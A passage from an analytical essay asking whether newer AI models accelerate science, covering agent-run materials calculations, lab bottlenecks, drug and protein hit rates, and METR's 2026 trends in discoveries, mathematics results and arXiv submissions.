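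*Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026) tested a harder method, used for molecules whose electrons have no single dominant arrangement. Given all the details of a published calculation, agents reproduced 42% of the targets on the first attempt and 75% within seven. If every attempt at every target had an independent 42% chance of success, seven attempts would have reproduced 98%, so some targets must be much harder than others. In a separate part of the study, written guidance from experts made the agents considerably more reliable.

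Pires and colleagues think that running DFT is no longer the main difficulty. They say that a leading coding agent with access to a computing cluster can already write, run and debug a DFT calculation by itself, but lacks data that are not on the web. To test this, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task with three different sets of tools. The task was to find a cheap, non-toxic solar material that was possible to make and that nobody had tried in a solar cell.

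With web search alone, the agent took a minute to suggest a compound that the literature already discusses. When it could also use the group's database and specialised models, it found a less obvious candidate but could not give energies for the proposed synthesis. The full set of tools added written procedures and a "reaction graph", a table of what happens when any two of 193,416 stable compounds are combined. In a run of four minutes and 20 seconds with these tools, the agent chose Sr₂ZnP₂, which chemists had made once, in 2011. It proposed a heating schedule, warned that ordinary silica and alumina containers would react with the product, and noted that half the zinc sites in the real compound are empty, which might change its band gap.

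The reaction graph covers 18.7 billion pairs of compounds and took 15,533 core-hours to compute, or about three milliseconds per pair. Users still need some judgement to interpret it. When Pires and colleagues ranked possible recipes by how much energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ones chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions involve substances that chemists avoid handling. The graph also wrongly implies that strontium sulfide doesn't react with water. The agent noticed this error and proposed soaking a sample to test it.

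In a follow-up task, the agent chose Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅, estimated its band gap as 1.0 to 1.6 electronvolts, and asked for a better calculation before anyone tried an experiment. The researchers did that calculation and got 0.98, which is too low for a good solar cell. A structure the agent had kept as a backup came out at 1.63. The requested calculation therefore showed that the agent had ranked the two wrongly.

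Each of these answers comes from a single run, and nobody has yet made the proposed materials. The comparison is still encouraging for the fixed-model condition, because the same language model made better proposals when it had better data and tools. The comparison also suggests that this kind of coverage has grown quickly. At titotal's conference, which seems to have taken place in 2025, speakers mentioned language models only in two offhand jokes.

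### Measuring coverage

The claim about coverage would be easier to test with a grid. Each row would be a field, and the columns would be four stages of research:

- **Predict:** calculate whether a material or event is possible and what its properties will be.
- **Make:** produce it, or bring it about in an experiment.
- **Measure:** find out reliably what happened.
- **Explain:** say why, well enough to predict a new case.

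For each cell, experts would choose a set of cases, a required accuracy and a budget in advance. The cell's score would be the share of cases in which existing tools succeed. A second score could record how often a language model succeeds with the same tools and no human help. Some cells would stay blank because they describe tasks nobody needs to do, such as making weather.

Averaging the scores would be misleading, because a new material has to get through every stage. A field that scored 0.8 for predicting, 0.24 for making and 0.9 for measuring would average 0.65, but only 17% of cases would get through all three stages if success at one didn't affect the odds at the next.

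Superconductors make a useful first row. They carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. In conventional ones, vibrations of the atoms cause electrons to pair up, and physicists have a good theory of how this happens. There is too little evidence for proper scores, but the row would look roughly like this:

| Stage | What existing tools and methods do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
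| Predict | Pires and colleagues have about 145,000 calculations, and a specialised model that matches them to within 1.35 kelvin on average | More accurate theory and comparison with measured samples |
| Make | Di Gianluca and colleagues tried three predicted superconductors; one formed, and it was already known | Recipes, including failed ones |
| Measure | Laboratories can test resistance and magnetism once they have a good sample | Pure samples, and faster instruments for large numbers of them |
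| Explain | The standard theory works well for conventional superconductors | An accepted theory for others, such as the copper oxides |

The score for prediction would depend on how accurate the answer has to be. A standard formula for the critical temperature is

*T = (ω / 1.2) × exp(−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ)))*

where *ω* is a typical vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, *λ* is how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons, and *μ* represents the repulsion between electrons. With *ω* = 300 kelvin, *λ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.1, the critical temperature is 3.6 kelvin. The specialised model's average error in *λ* is 0.084, and raising *λ* by that much gives 6.3 kelvin. Researchers often just assume a value for *μ*, and choosing 0.13 instead of 0.1 would lower the original answer to 2.2 kelvin. That is accurate enough to pick out a superconductor that works at 40 kelvin, but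 not to rank a list of weak ones.

A better language model would probably help most with theory. Physicists still need a more accurate functional and an accepted explanation of the copper oxides, and newer models are much better at difficult mathematics. A new theory would still have to agree with measurements. A better model would help less with routine predictions, since existing agents can already run many of the calculations.

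A lack of data is the main obstacle to making things. A better model might get more out of published recipes, but it can't learn from failures that nobody recorded. Measurement mostly needs instruments and samples, and an agent can help operate the instruments only after somebody has built them.

Other rows would have different gaps. Engineers who design heat exchangers or car suspensions have good equations but slow simulations, so they need faster specialised models and more computing power. Developers of structural materials need measurements that connect microstructure with strength. In quantum computing, IFP sees one bottleneck in algorithms, which a better language model might well help invent. It sees another in building more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, partly because they are hard to manufacture precisely enough.

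## Would better models help where experiments are slow?

In much of biology, chemistry and medicine, researchers can't calculate the answers they need, so they spend a large part of each project waiting for experiments. A better model can't make cells grow or mice age faster, but it could save a lot of time if it chose experiments well enough that a laboratory needed fewer. There is little evidence on whether newer models do this.

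### What scientists say has become slow

In a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues catalogued specialised models, analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini, and surveyed scientists about where their work now gets stuck. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

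Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the respondents said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

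Scientists also have to check what the models produce. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. (Gamble gives the first figure as 88%.) Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter on checking still saves more than five hours. The share was highest in the health and life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean a laboratory test.

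The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. The answers are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. A scientist who had lost a grant or a technician would have a growing backlog with or without AI.

Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that his team did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, so it is hard to know what would help. If most of them are good, scientists need more laboratories, and a better model would mainly add to the hypotheses waiting to be tested. If most are poor, a model that could pick out the good ones would be very valuable. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering and expects AI to help choose among them.

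Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the same imbalance. Agents can now produce many ideas and candidate solutions at relatively low cost, but testing them is still slow and expensive. The gap is widening in most disciplines.

Scientists don't yet use language models much to choose what to test. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of scientific sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% and 2.1%, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026)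 studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

This may be a sign of capability overhang, since existing models could presumably suggest many more experiments than scientists ask them for. But scientists may also have tried the suggestions and found them poor. The share of sessions is only a rough guide to importance, because one good idea can keep a laboratory busy for a year.

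### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

Suppose a project takes 40 weeks of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 60 weeks of experiments. A model that did everything except the experiments instantly would shorten the project from 100 weeks to 60, making it about 1.67 times as fast. No model could speed it up further if the laboratory still had to run the same experiments at the same pace.

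Now suppose that a model cuts the thinking to 4 weeks and also chooses experiments well enough to halve the number needed. The project takes 34 weeks and is 2.9 times as fast, even though this model thinks more slowly than the instant one. In general,

*speed-up = 1 / (t/a + (1 − t)/b)*

where *t* is the share of the project spent thinking, *a* is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and *b* is how many times fewer experiments the project needs. When *b* = 1, this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a system.

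Scientists who already use AI have less thinking time left to save. If an existing model has cut the thinking to 10 weeks, the comparison looks like this:

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 weeks | 60 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Existing model | 10 weeks | 60 weeks | 70 weeks |
| New model that only thinks faster | 4 weeks | 60 weeks | 64 weeks |
| New model that also halves the experiments | 4 weeks | 30 weeks | 34 weeks |

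The first new model saves six weeks out of 70, and the second saves more than half. Better software may save some of those six weeks without a new model. Google's *Gemini for Science* reports that Science Skills, a bundle of instructions that helps agents use more than 30 life-science databases and tools, cuts some analyses from hours to minutes. So in fields where experiments are slow, the case for better models depends mostly on whether they raise the hit rate.

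Most scientists seem to expect the other kind of gain. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. Finishing tasks faster raises *a*, which is subject to the limit of 1.67 in the example.

A higher hit rate saves the most time when a laboratory tests candidates one after another. If each candidate has a probability *p* of working, the laboratory needs *1/p* tests on average to find one that does, so doubling *p* halves the average wait. Many laboratories test candidates in batches, which makes the saving smaller. Suppose a batch of 20 takes 12 weeks. With a hit rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that the whole batch fails, and the first success takes 18.7 weeks on average. With a hit rate of 10%, the average is 13.7 weeks. Doubling the hit rate saves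 27% of the time, though it also gives the laboratory twice as many successes to choose from.

Anthropic has tried to estimate what these limits mean for research output. According to Radar Digital, its report finds that scientists in fields such as biology and chemistry spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Its economic model then calculates how much more research the same budget would produce:

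| | With current AI, widely adopted | If AI did all the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

On these figures, going from full use of current AI to AI that can do all the thinking would raise output about eightfold in computing, but only two- or threefold in chemistry. Even a doubling would be a very large gain for a laboratory science.

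These are modelled results from a company that sells AI, and nobody has observed such gains. The model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, so the chemistry figure is probably too high. It also doesn't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses, so the figure could be too low if better AI models raised the share of hypotheses that prove correct.

The model also measures how much work scientists get done, which can grow faster than any one project speeds up, because a biologist can start a second experiment while the cells for the first are growing. A funder who wants more results overall therefore has more to gain from fast thinking than a patient waiting for one drug.

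### Do newer models choose better experiments?

The most encouraging medical example comes from Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that uses many copies of a model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

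Five drugs are far too few to measure a hit rate, even though two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked and neither of Peltz's two did. If two of the five were going to work no matter who picked them, Co-Scientist would have had both by chance 30% of the time. Its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The company that built the system also chose to publicize this test, and it would have had less reason to do so if Peltz's picks had done better.

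In another case, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They found that some of the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Before the team published this answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked the correct one first.

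Good ranking could save a lot of time here. If each hypothesis takes a year to test, a laboratory that tests the five in random order needs three years on average to reach the right one, but only one year if it tests the right one first. Ranking doesn't shorten the test itself, though, and much of the team's decade went on proving the hypothesis. The example also dates from 2024, so it is evidence that a model several generations old could choose well at least once.

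Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* mentions a similar system, Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin identified a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people. A single candidate doesn't establish a hit rate either. To estimate one, researchers would have to count all the other candidates they tested. To judge the system, they would also have to test the candidates an expert would have picked.

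A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that the laboratory did not run the experiment Robin proposed. The proposal called for fragments of light-sensitive cells and fresh cells from the layer that supports the retina, but the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line, which were quicker and easier to get. A better model might have proposed a more informative experiment, but the laboratory might have simplified that one too.

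The same reader suggested testing two or three low-ranked candidates along with the top ones, over several screens, as a cheap way to check whether an AI system's ranking is any good. If the top candidates don't succeed more often, the ranking isn't helping, however much experts agree with it. Any laboratory could do this with an existing model.

OpenAI's 322 protein designs are a much larger sample, and 35 of them were binders. If the designs were independent, the true hit rate would probably lie between about 8% and 15%. But more than half of the hits were for one of the five targets, IL-17A, so a different set of targets could have given a very different hit rate.

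The difficulty of the task also has a large effect on the hit rate. In another part of the same project, the models received a known protein structure and only had to write a new amino-acid sequence for it. Faisal reports that 85% of the designs for the protein MDM2 bound their target, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. When the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 variants still bound one target and 179 of 272 still bound another. A laboratory can therefore raise its hit rate several times over by giving the models an easier task.

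Hit rates can be a misleading measure of progress. About half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safer projects succeed more often, so the hit rate could rise while the discoveries became less interesting. The average value of a test is roughly the hit rate multiplied by the value of a hit, so a model that doubled the hit rate but halved the value of each hit would add nothing.

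The 10.9% hit rate also depends on the specialised models that generated the sequences and screened the candidates. Better versions of these tools might raise it without any change to GPT-6.2. A better general model is unlikely to replace all of them soon. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted a protein's whole structure from its sequence, it scored 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2, one of the screening tools, scored 0.93.

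### The missing comparison with an older model

All 322 designs came from GPT-6.2, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory hit rate for an older model on the same task. A direct comparison would involve giving an older model the same five proteins and screening tools, and having the same laboratory make both models' designs.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 on a computer, and oaoage reports that they scored 0.41 and 0.57 at ranking mutations. These scores allow a rough estimate of what a laboratory would gain from the newer model, if we assume that they are rank correlations, that the predictions and the true effects both follow a bell curve, and that a "hit" is a mutation whose true effect is in the best tenth. A laboratory that tested only the model's top tenth would have a hit rate of about 28% with GPT-5.6 and about 38% with GPT-6.2, which means 3.6 tests per hit with the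 older model and 2.6 with the newer one.

That would be a useful improvement, but a laboratory that could run 40% more tests would do about as well with the older model. The estimate may also overstate how well both models would do on a new protein, because they may have memorised some of the test material.

A direct laboratory comparison would need about 180 designs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 10.9%. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 1,050 from each. A company that has already paid for 322 tests could afford the smaller comparison, which would be far more informative than another benchmark.

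Better models might also help by predicting more accurately which of their proposals are likely to fail. Suppose a model proposes 100 candidates, of which ten will work. If it gives them all the same chance of success, the laboratory has to test all 100 to find the ten. If it can separate 20 candidates with a 40% chance of success from 80 with a 2.5% chance, the laboratory can test just the 20 and expect to find eight that work, even though the 100 candidates are the same.

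AlphaFold already reports its confidence in each part of a predicted structure. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, wants language models to do the same, but Google DeepMind describes this as an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning. Developers who make an agent more cautious to improve its reliability may also push it towards ideas that everybody already knows.

Even without a new foundation model, a laboratory could learn when to trust an existing one by freezing it and recording its predictions and their results. The records might show, for example, that the model's suggestions about enzymes work twice as often as its suggestions about receptors. This would take many tests, though, and a company that replaced the model every ten weeks would keep making the records out of date.

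### What automated laboratories can and can't do

Robots might shorten the queue of experiments even if better models can't yet. An automated laboratory can work at night, repeat a procedure exactly and test many candidates at once. The experiment in which GPT-5 helped cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% suited this kind of laboratory, because the robots could run many small variations of the same procedure and measure every result the same way. Berkeley's A-Lab does something similar with powders.

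Most experiments are harder to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories staffed by AI agents, told Hall that automated physical laboratories are still fairly limited, mostly to some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials also raise safety problems that software doesn't, and many existing automated laboratories are prohibitively expensive.

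Robots also can't speed up chemical reactions or cell growth. They can run more experiments at once, which produces more results, but each one takes just as long. If a cell experiment takes six weeks and each round depends on the last, five rounds take 30 weeks, whether the laboratory tests ten candidates per round or 1,000.

A low hit rate matters less when a laboratory can test 1,000 candidates in a round. At a 1% hit rate, a round of ten has about a 90% chance of producing no hits, while a round of 1,000 should produce about ten. Laboratories can therefore partly make up for the lack of a better model where tests are cheap and robots can run them in parallel. The hit rate matters much more in a study of ageing mice, which may have room for perhaps four treatments a year.

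Governments and companies are paying for more laboratory capacity, and they could continue to do so even if model development stopped. Google DeepMind says the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. The company also has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it funds independent scientists to test hypotheses they produced with Co-Scientist.

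Periodic Labs, the physics and materials startup, also plans to train models on its laboratories' results, which could include the failed experiments that published papers leave out.

In principle, the measurements could be used in training the way a program's scores are in mathematics. The model would propose an experiment, the robots would run it, and training would make proposals like the successful ones more likely. But training can take many attempts. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model on single mathematical problems, each run used 25,600 attempts, at about two cents an attempt. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would need 256 days to make that many attempts, which would cost $1.28 million at $50 an experiment. Each experiment can reveal more than a single score, and simulations could supply most of the early training, so the number needed might be much lower, but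 training would still be slow.

If training on laboratory results worked, laboratories could help improve models as well as substitute for better ones. If general models were frozen, Periodic Labs could still put its results in a model's prompt or use them to train a specialised model, but it could not train a better general model. A freeze would therefore make automated laboratories somewhat less valuable. Without a freeze, spending money on laboratories instead of better models may lead to better models anyway.

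### Grants, permits and waiting lists

Blekhman thinks that even this discussion is about the wrong bottleneck. He argues that AI speeds up literature searches, hypotheses and data analysis, but that other steps cause most of the delays in biomedical projects. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it succeeds at all. Recruiting patients for a study can take years. Researchers need approval for work on people, animals and dangerous microbes, universities negotiate data-sharing contracts, and journals struggle to find reviewers.

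Blekhman points out that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. He chose the 5% as an illustration, and it leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI also speeds up. His calculation also leaves out the possibility that better hypotheses would mean fewer experiments. But he is right that the 100-week project above is assumed to be already funded.

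Suppose the same project also involves 100 weeks of waiting for money and permits. It would take 170 weeks with the existing model and 134 weeks with the new model that halves the experiments. Keeping the existing model but reducing the waiting to 20 weeks would cut the total to 90. If these numbers are at all typical, faster funding and permits would shorten the project more than the best model in the table would.

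This may overstate the problem, for two reasons. Established laboratories usually have several grants and work on one project while they wait for the next, so delays slow them less than they slow a scientist with one new idea. Running fewer experiments can also mean applying for fewer permits and less money. But neither helps a young researcher whose first grant takes 18 months, and better models may make the queues longer if everyone uses them to write more applications.

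Blekhman compares AI in science to computers in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on them but saw little gain in productivity until the late 1990s. In his account, the gain came only after companies had reorganised their work around them. He expects AI to bring large benefits to science too, but only once funders, universities and journals have changed. On this view, neither existing models nor better ones would speed up biomedical research much until then.

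Blekhman's best example is Capable, a startup that announced it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. To work this quickly, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the laboratory, rather than the AI, produced the speed-up.

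That seems right, but it also makes better models more valuable to Capable than to a slower laboratory. If the experiments in the 100-week project took 6 weeks instead of 60, the project would take 16 weeks with the existing model and 10 with a new model that only thought faster. With the slow laboratory, the same new model also saved six weeks, but out of 70. As laboratories get faster, thinking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the case for better models gets stronger.

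Few laboratories can copy this for every disease. Blekhman notes that some mouse models of disease give no meaningful results until the animals are old, and having veterinarians on standby can't shorten that wait. Projects that depend on such mice have the most to gain from an AI model that picks the right experiment the first time.

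## Has discovery sped up as models have improved?

Better models and better use of old ones should both eventually increase the number of discoveries people make each year. If better models drive discovery, the rate should rise when they arrive and then level off until the next ones. If the capability overhang matters more, the rate should climb as use spreads, even between releases.

In its August 2026 note, METR looked for such bends in every series of discoveries it could find, using January 2026 as the point where the effects of AI might become visible. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster algorithm. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. These are some of its series:

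| Series | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Combinatorics papers submitted to arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 377 in January, 743 in July |
| Problems solved from Ben Green's list of 100 | 13 from 2019 to 2025 | 3 by August, one of them only in part |
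| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | Up about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

Disclosures of software security flaws have risen most sharply. If they continue at their current rate, cURL, a tool for transferring data, will have about eight times as many flaws disclosed in 2026 as in 2025, and OpenSSL, an encryption library, about eleven times as many. METR could link the discovery of 15 of cURL's 36 flaws and at least 18 of OpenSSL's 39 to AI. But it could do so for only 37 of Firefox's 342 flaws and 26 of Microsoft's 1,927, although Microsoft's total was also growing quickly. Either many people use AI without saying so, or companies are also searching harder without it.

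Many of the new finds are minor. Twelve of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The extra flaws may still have been worth finding, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, and a flaw fixed in time may never be exploited.

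### Mathematics up to December 2026

METR judged, on weaker evidence, that mathematics had probably sped up. Combinatorics submissions to arXiv, the largest server for papers posted before peer review, doubled between January and July. Three problems on Green's list were also solved in about eight months, two of them with AI. At the earlier pace of just under two a year, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in that time.

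When METR wrote in August, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. AI has since helped to settle two more, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both are also on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, as is the Jacobian conjecture. Four of Smale's problems were settled in the 27 years to 2025, and these three in 2026. At the earlier rate, the chance of settling three in one year would be less than 1 in 1,000.

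OpenAI released a much larger number of results on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and organised the resulting papers into 372 groups. (Konstantin Kakaes counts slightly more results, 377.) *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the results as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Early in the year, The Decoder reported success rates of 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but it suggests improvement, as the famous cases do.

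The October results also took fairly little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, whereas TechSpot reports that the company spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. If the three hours leave out failed attempts, and those took as long as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours. Even 32 hours per result suggests that the acceleration goes beyond a few famous problems on which companies spent heavily.

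The timing of the acceleration is much harder to determine. A monthly chart of solved problems would show an enormous jump in October, but only because OpenAI published the proofs that month. The model may have found them at any time in the preceding weeks.

The Erdős problems provide a longer record. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, or five to six a month. The online tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 171 such changes from October 2025 to September 2026, or about 14 a month. But within that period the number fell from 96 in the first six months to 75 in the last six, when GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came out.

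One likely reason is that AI solved the easiest problems first. The value of the solutions can rise even as their number falls. In the second half of the year, AI solved the unit distance problem, which mattered more than dozens of the earlier ones. Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved only about three to five Erdős problems as important and difficult as the 68 he chose for Epoch AI's benchmark.

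The dates are unreliable too. Bloom warns that a problem's status on his website may change weeks, months or even decades after somebody solves it. Scientific American reports that many of the early changes came from AI searching the literature, and a 1977 proof that AI found in 2025 shouldn't be counted as a 2025 discovery.

### Why records have not meant faster progress

METR found no clear change in any of its seven series on algorithms and optimisation. The series cover two competitions to train small AI models quickly, text compression, chess, matrix multiplication, and two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

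Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength, between 2013 and 2026. Its developers credited a language model in only one change to the program, which made it 0.6% faster. In matrix multiplication, multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n^ω* operations. The best proven upper bound on *ω* fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements since 2010, all proved by people, have lowered it by only 0.0024.

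Some of these series could hardly have shown a change by August. The maker of Gurobi, a mixed-integer programming solver, publishes one speed figure a year, and METR had no figure for 2026. Nobody has beaten the compression record since October 2023. With data this sparse, the lack of a visible change in trend is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, is documented much more fully. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of these records were credited to AI agents, always jointly with a person. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. None of the four contributions was a deep new idea, but METR says a random sample of recent human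 records would look much the same.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in January 2026 that researchers can set records on optimisation problems very cheaply. METR expected such methods to speed up progress overall and can't fully explain why they haven't.

Part of the answer may be that the number of records doesn't measure how much the answers have improved. The mathematical records that Yuksekgonul and colleagues set were tiny improvements. A hundred like them would be an impressive number of records, but the answers would be barely better.

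The choice of problems also matters. METR (2026) noted in July that such records are hard to generalise from when failures go unreported, and hard to compare with the human effort behind earlier records. A team looking for a record will naturally pick a problem where a program can score each answer in minutes and few people have already searched. In Stockfish, by contrast, detecting an improvement of two Elo points takes tens of thousands of games. One of Yuksekgonul's runs made 25,600 attempts, and testing that many candidate changes to Stockfish this thoroughly would take over a billion games.

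People have also put thousands of hours of work into the well-known competitions. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that a 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. An agent that joins now has to find improvements beyond those in the 82 records already set.

Companies may also be keeping their best optimisations private. METR quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made its text generation more than 15% more efficient, and such gains don't appear in any of the seven public series. Anthropic has limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, which could also make the public model less useful in a competition like the NanoGPT speedrun.

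### Newer models or wider use?

The number of discoveries in a month is *q × u*, where *u* is how much people use AI for research and *q* is the number of discoveries per unit of use. A better model raises *q*. METR's series measure only the product, so if discoveries double, *q* may have doubled, *u* may have doubled, or each may have risen by about 41%.

Frequent releases make the two even harder to separate. OpenAI releases a new model about every ten weeks. If each one raised *q* by 20%, the rate would go up in steps. If *u* grew by 2% a week instead, the rate would rise smoothly, by about 22% over ten weeks. With 14 solved Erdős problems a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about four, while a 20% step would move it by about three. Detecting one such step reliably would take about 30 months of data on each side of it, which is much longer than the time between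 releases.

Software flaws are much more numerous, but a better model and more money arrived at the same time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with it. The number found might have risen a good deal if someone had spent $100 million running the previous model.

METR offers four possible reasons why some fields sped up more than others, and they have different implications for frozen models:

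- **Spending.** People may simply have spent much more on finding software flaws. If so, spending more on existing models might speed up other fields too.
- **Difficulty.** Some kinds of discovery may suit language models better, perhaps because developers trained them more on those tasks. The slower fields might then need better models, or at least models with different training.
- **Secrecy.** Progress on algorithms may have sped up inside companies that don't publish it. There would then be less of a difference to explain.
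- **Data quality.** Poor records can hide an acceleration, so the fields with the clearest bends may just be those where people count discoveries carefully.

None of these can be ruled out on the public evidence, and several are probably true at once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four measures of AI ability began to improve faster around late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The clearest bends in METR's discovery trends came more than a year later, in 2026. Scientists may have needed that time to learn to use the models. But the same delay would occur if models had to pass some threshold before they could solve any open problem, in which case the discoveries did require better models.

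The papers themselves provide better evidence of slow adoption. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs from papers on arXiv. The errors it found, including simple slips in algebra, seem to have become slightly more common in 2025. They should have become rarer if mathematicians were routinely checking their drafts with AI. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes as a referee, but these matter less when comparing error rates between years. Many authors apparently weren't using a cheap check, so at least some capability overhang existed at the end of 2025.

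A cleaner test would track the discoveries made with one old model, preferably an open one, after its successors come out. If the monthly number kept rising while the weights stayed the same, the increase could only come from wider use, better methods or more spending.

### More papers, but how much more progress?

Submission counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools.

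The increase is recent and uneven. When Brand looked in June 2026, only the AI category stood out clearly, and much of its growth came from papers about language models, so some of the extra papers reflect interest in AI rather than faster research using it. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found that economics papers on arXiv had not surged, and that machine learning papers grew 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026.

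Brand also found no increase in theorems, figures or tables per paper. Researchers who were already posting before 2020 put their names on more papers each year, but their output was roughly flat once Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

From October 2026, the series also depends on an arXiv rule that limits each person to two submissions a month (Avasthi, 2026). Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time, rather than the amount of research, will determine how many papers get in. Submissions have kept rising so far, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But five co-authors can still submit ten papers between them, so future totals will partly reflect how people share their allowances.

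Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised if these papers added little. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they collected, progress stayed constant or even slowed. They call this gap between output and progress the *production-progress paradox*.

One of these measures counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of such papers has fallen, leaving the number of breakthroughs roughly constant. In a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades of the 20th century about as important as those from earlier ones, despite huge increases in money and staff. In 1970, 90% of the work behind the Nobel prizes was less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

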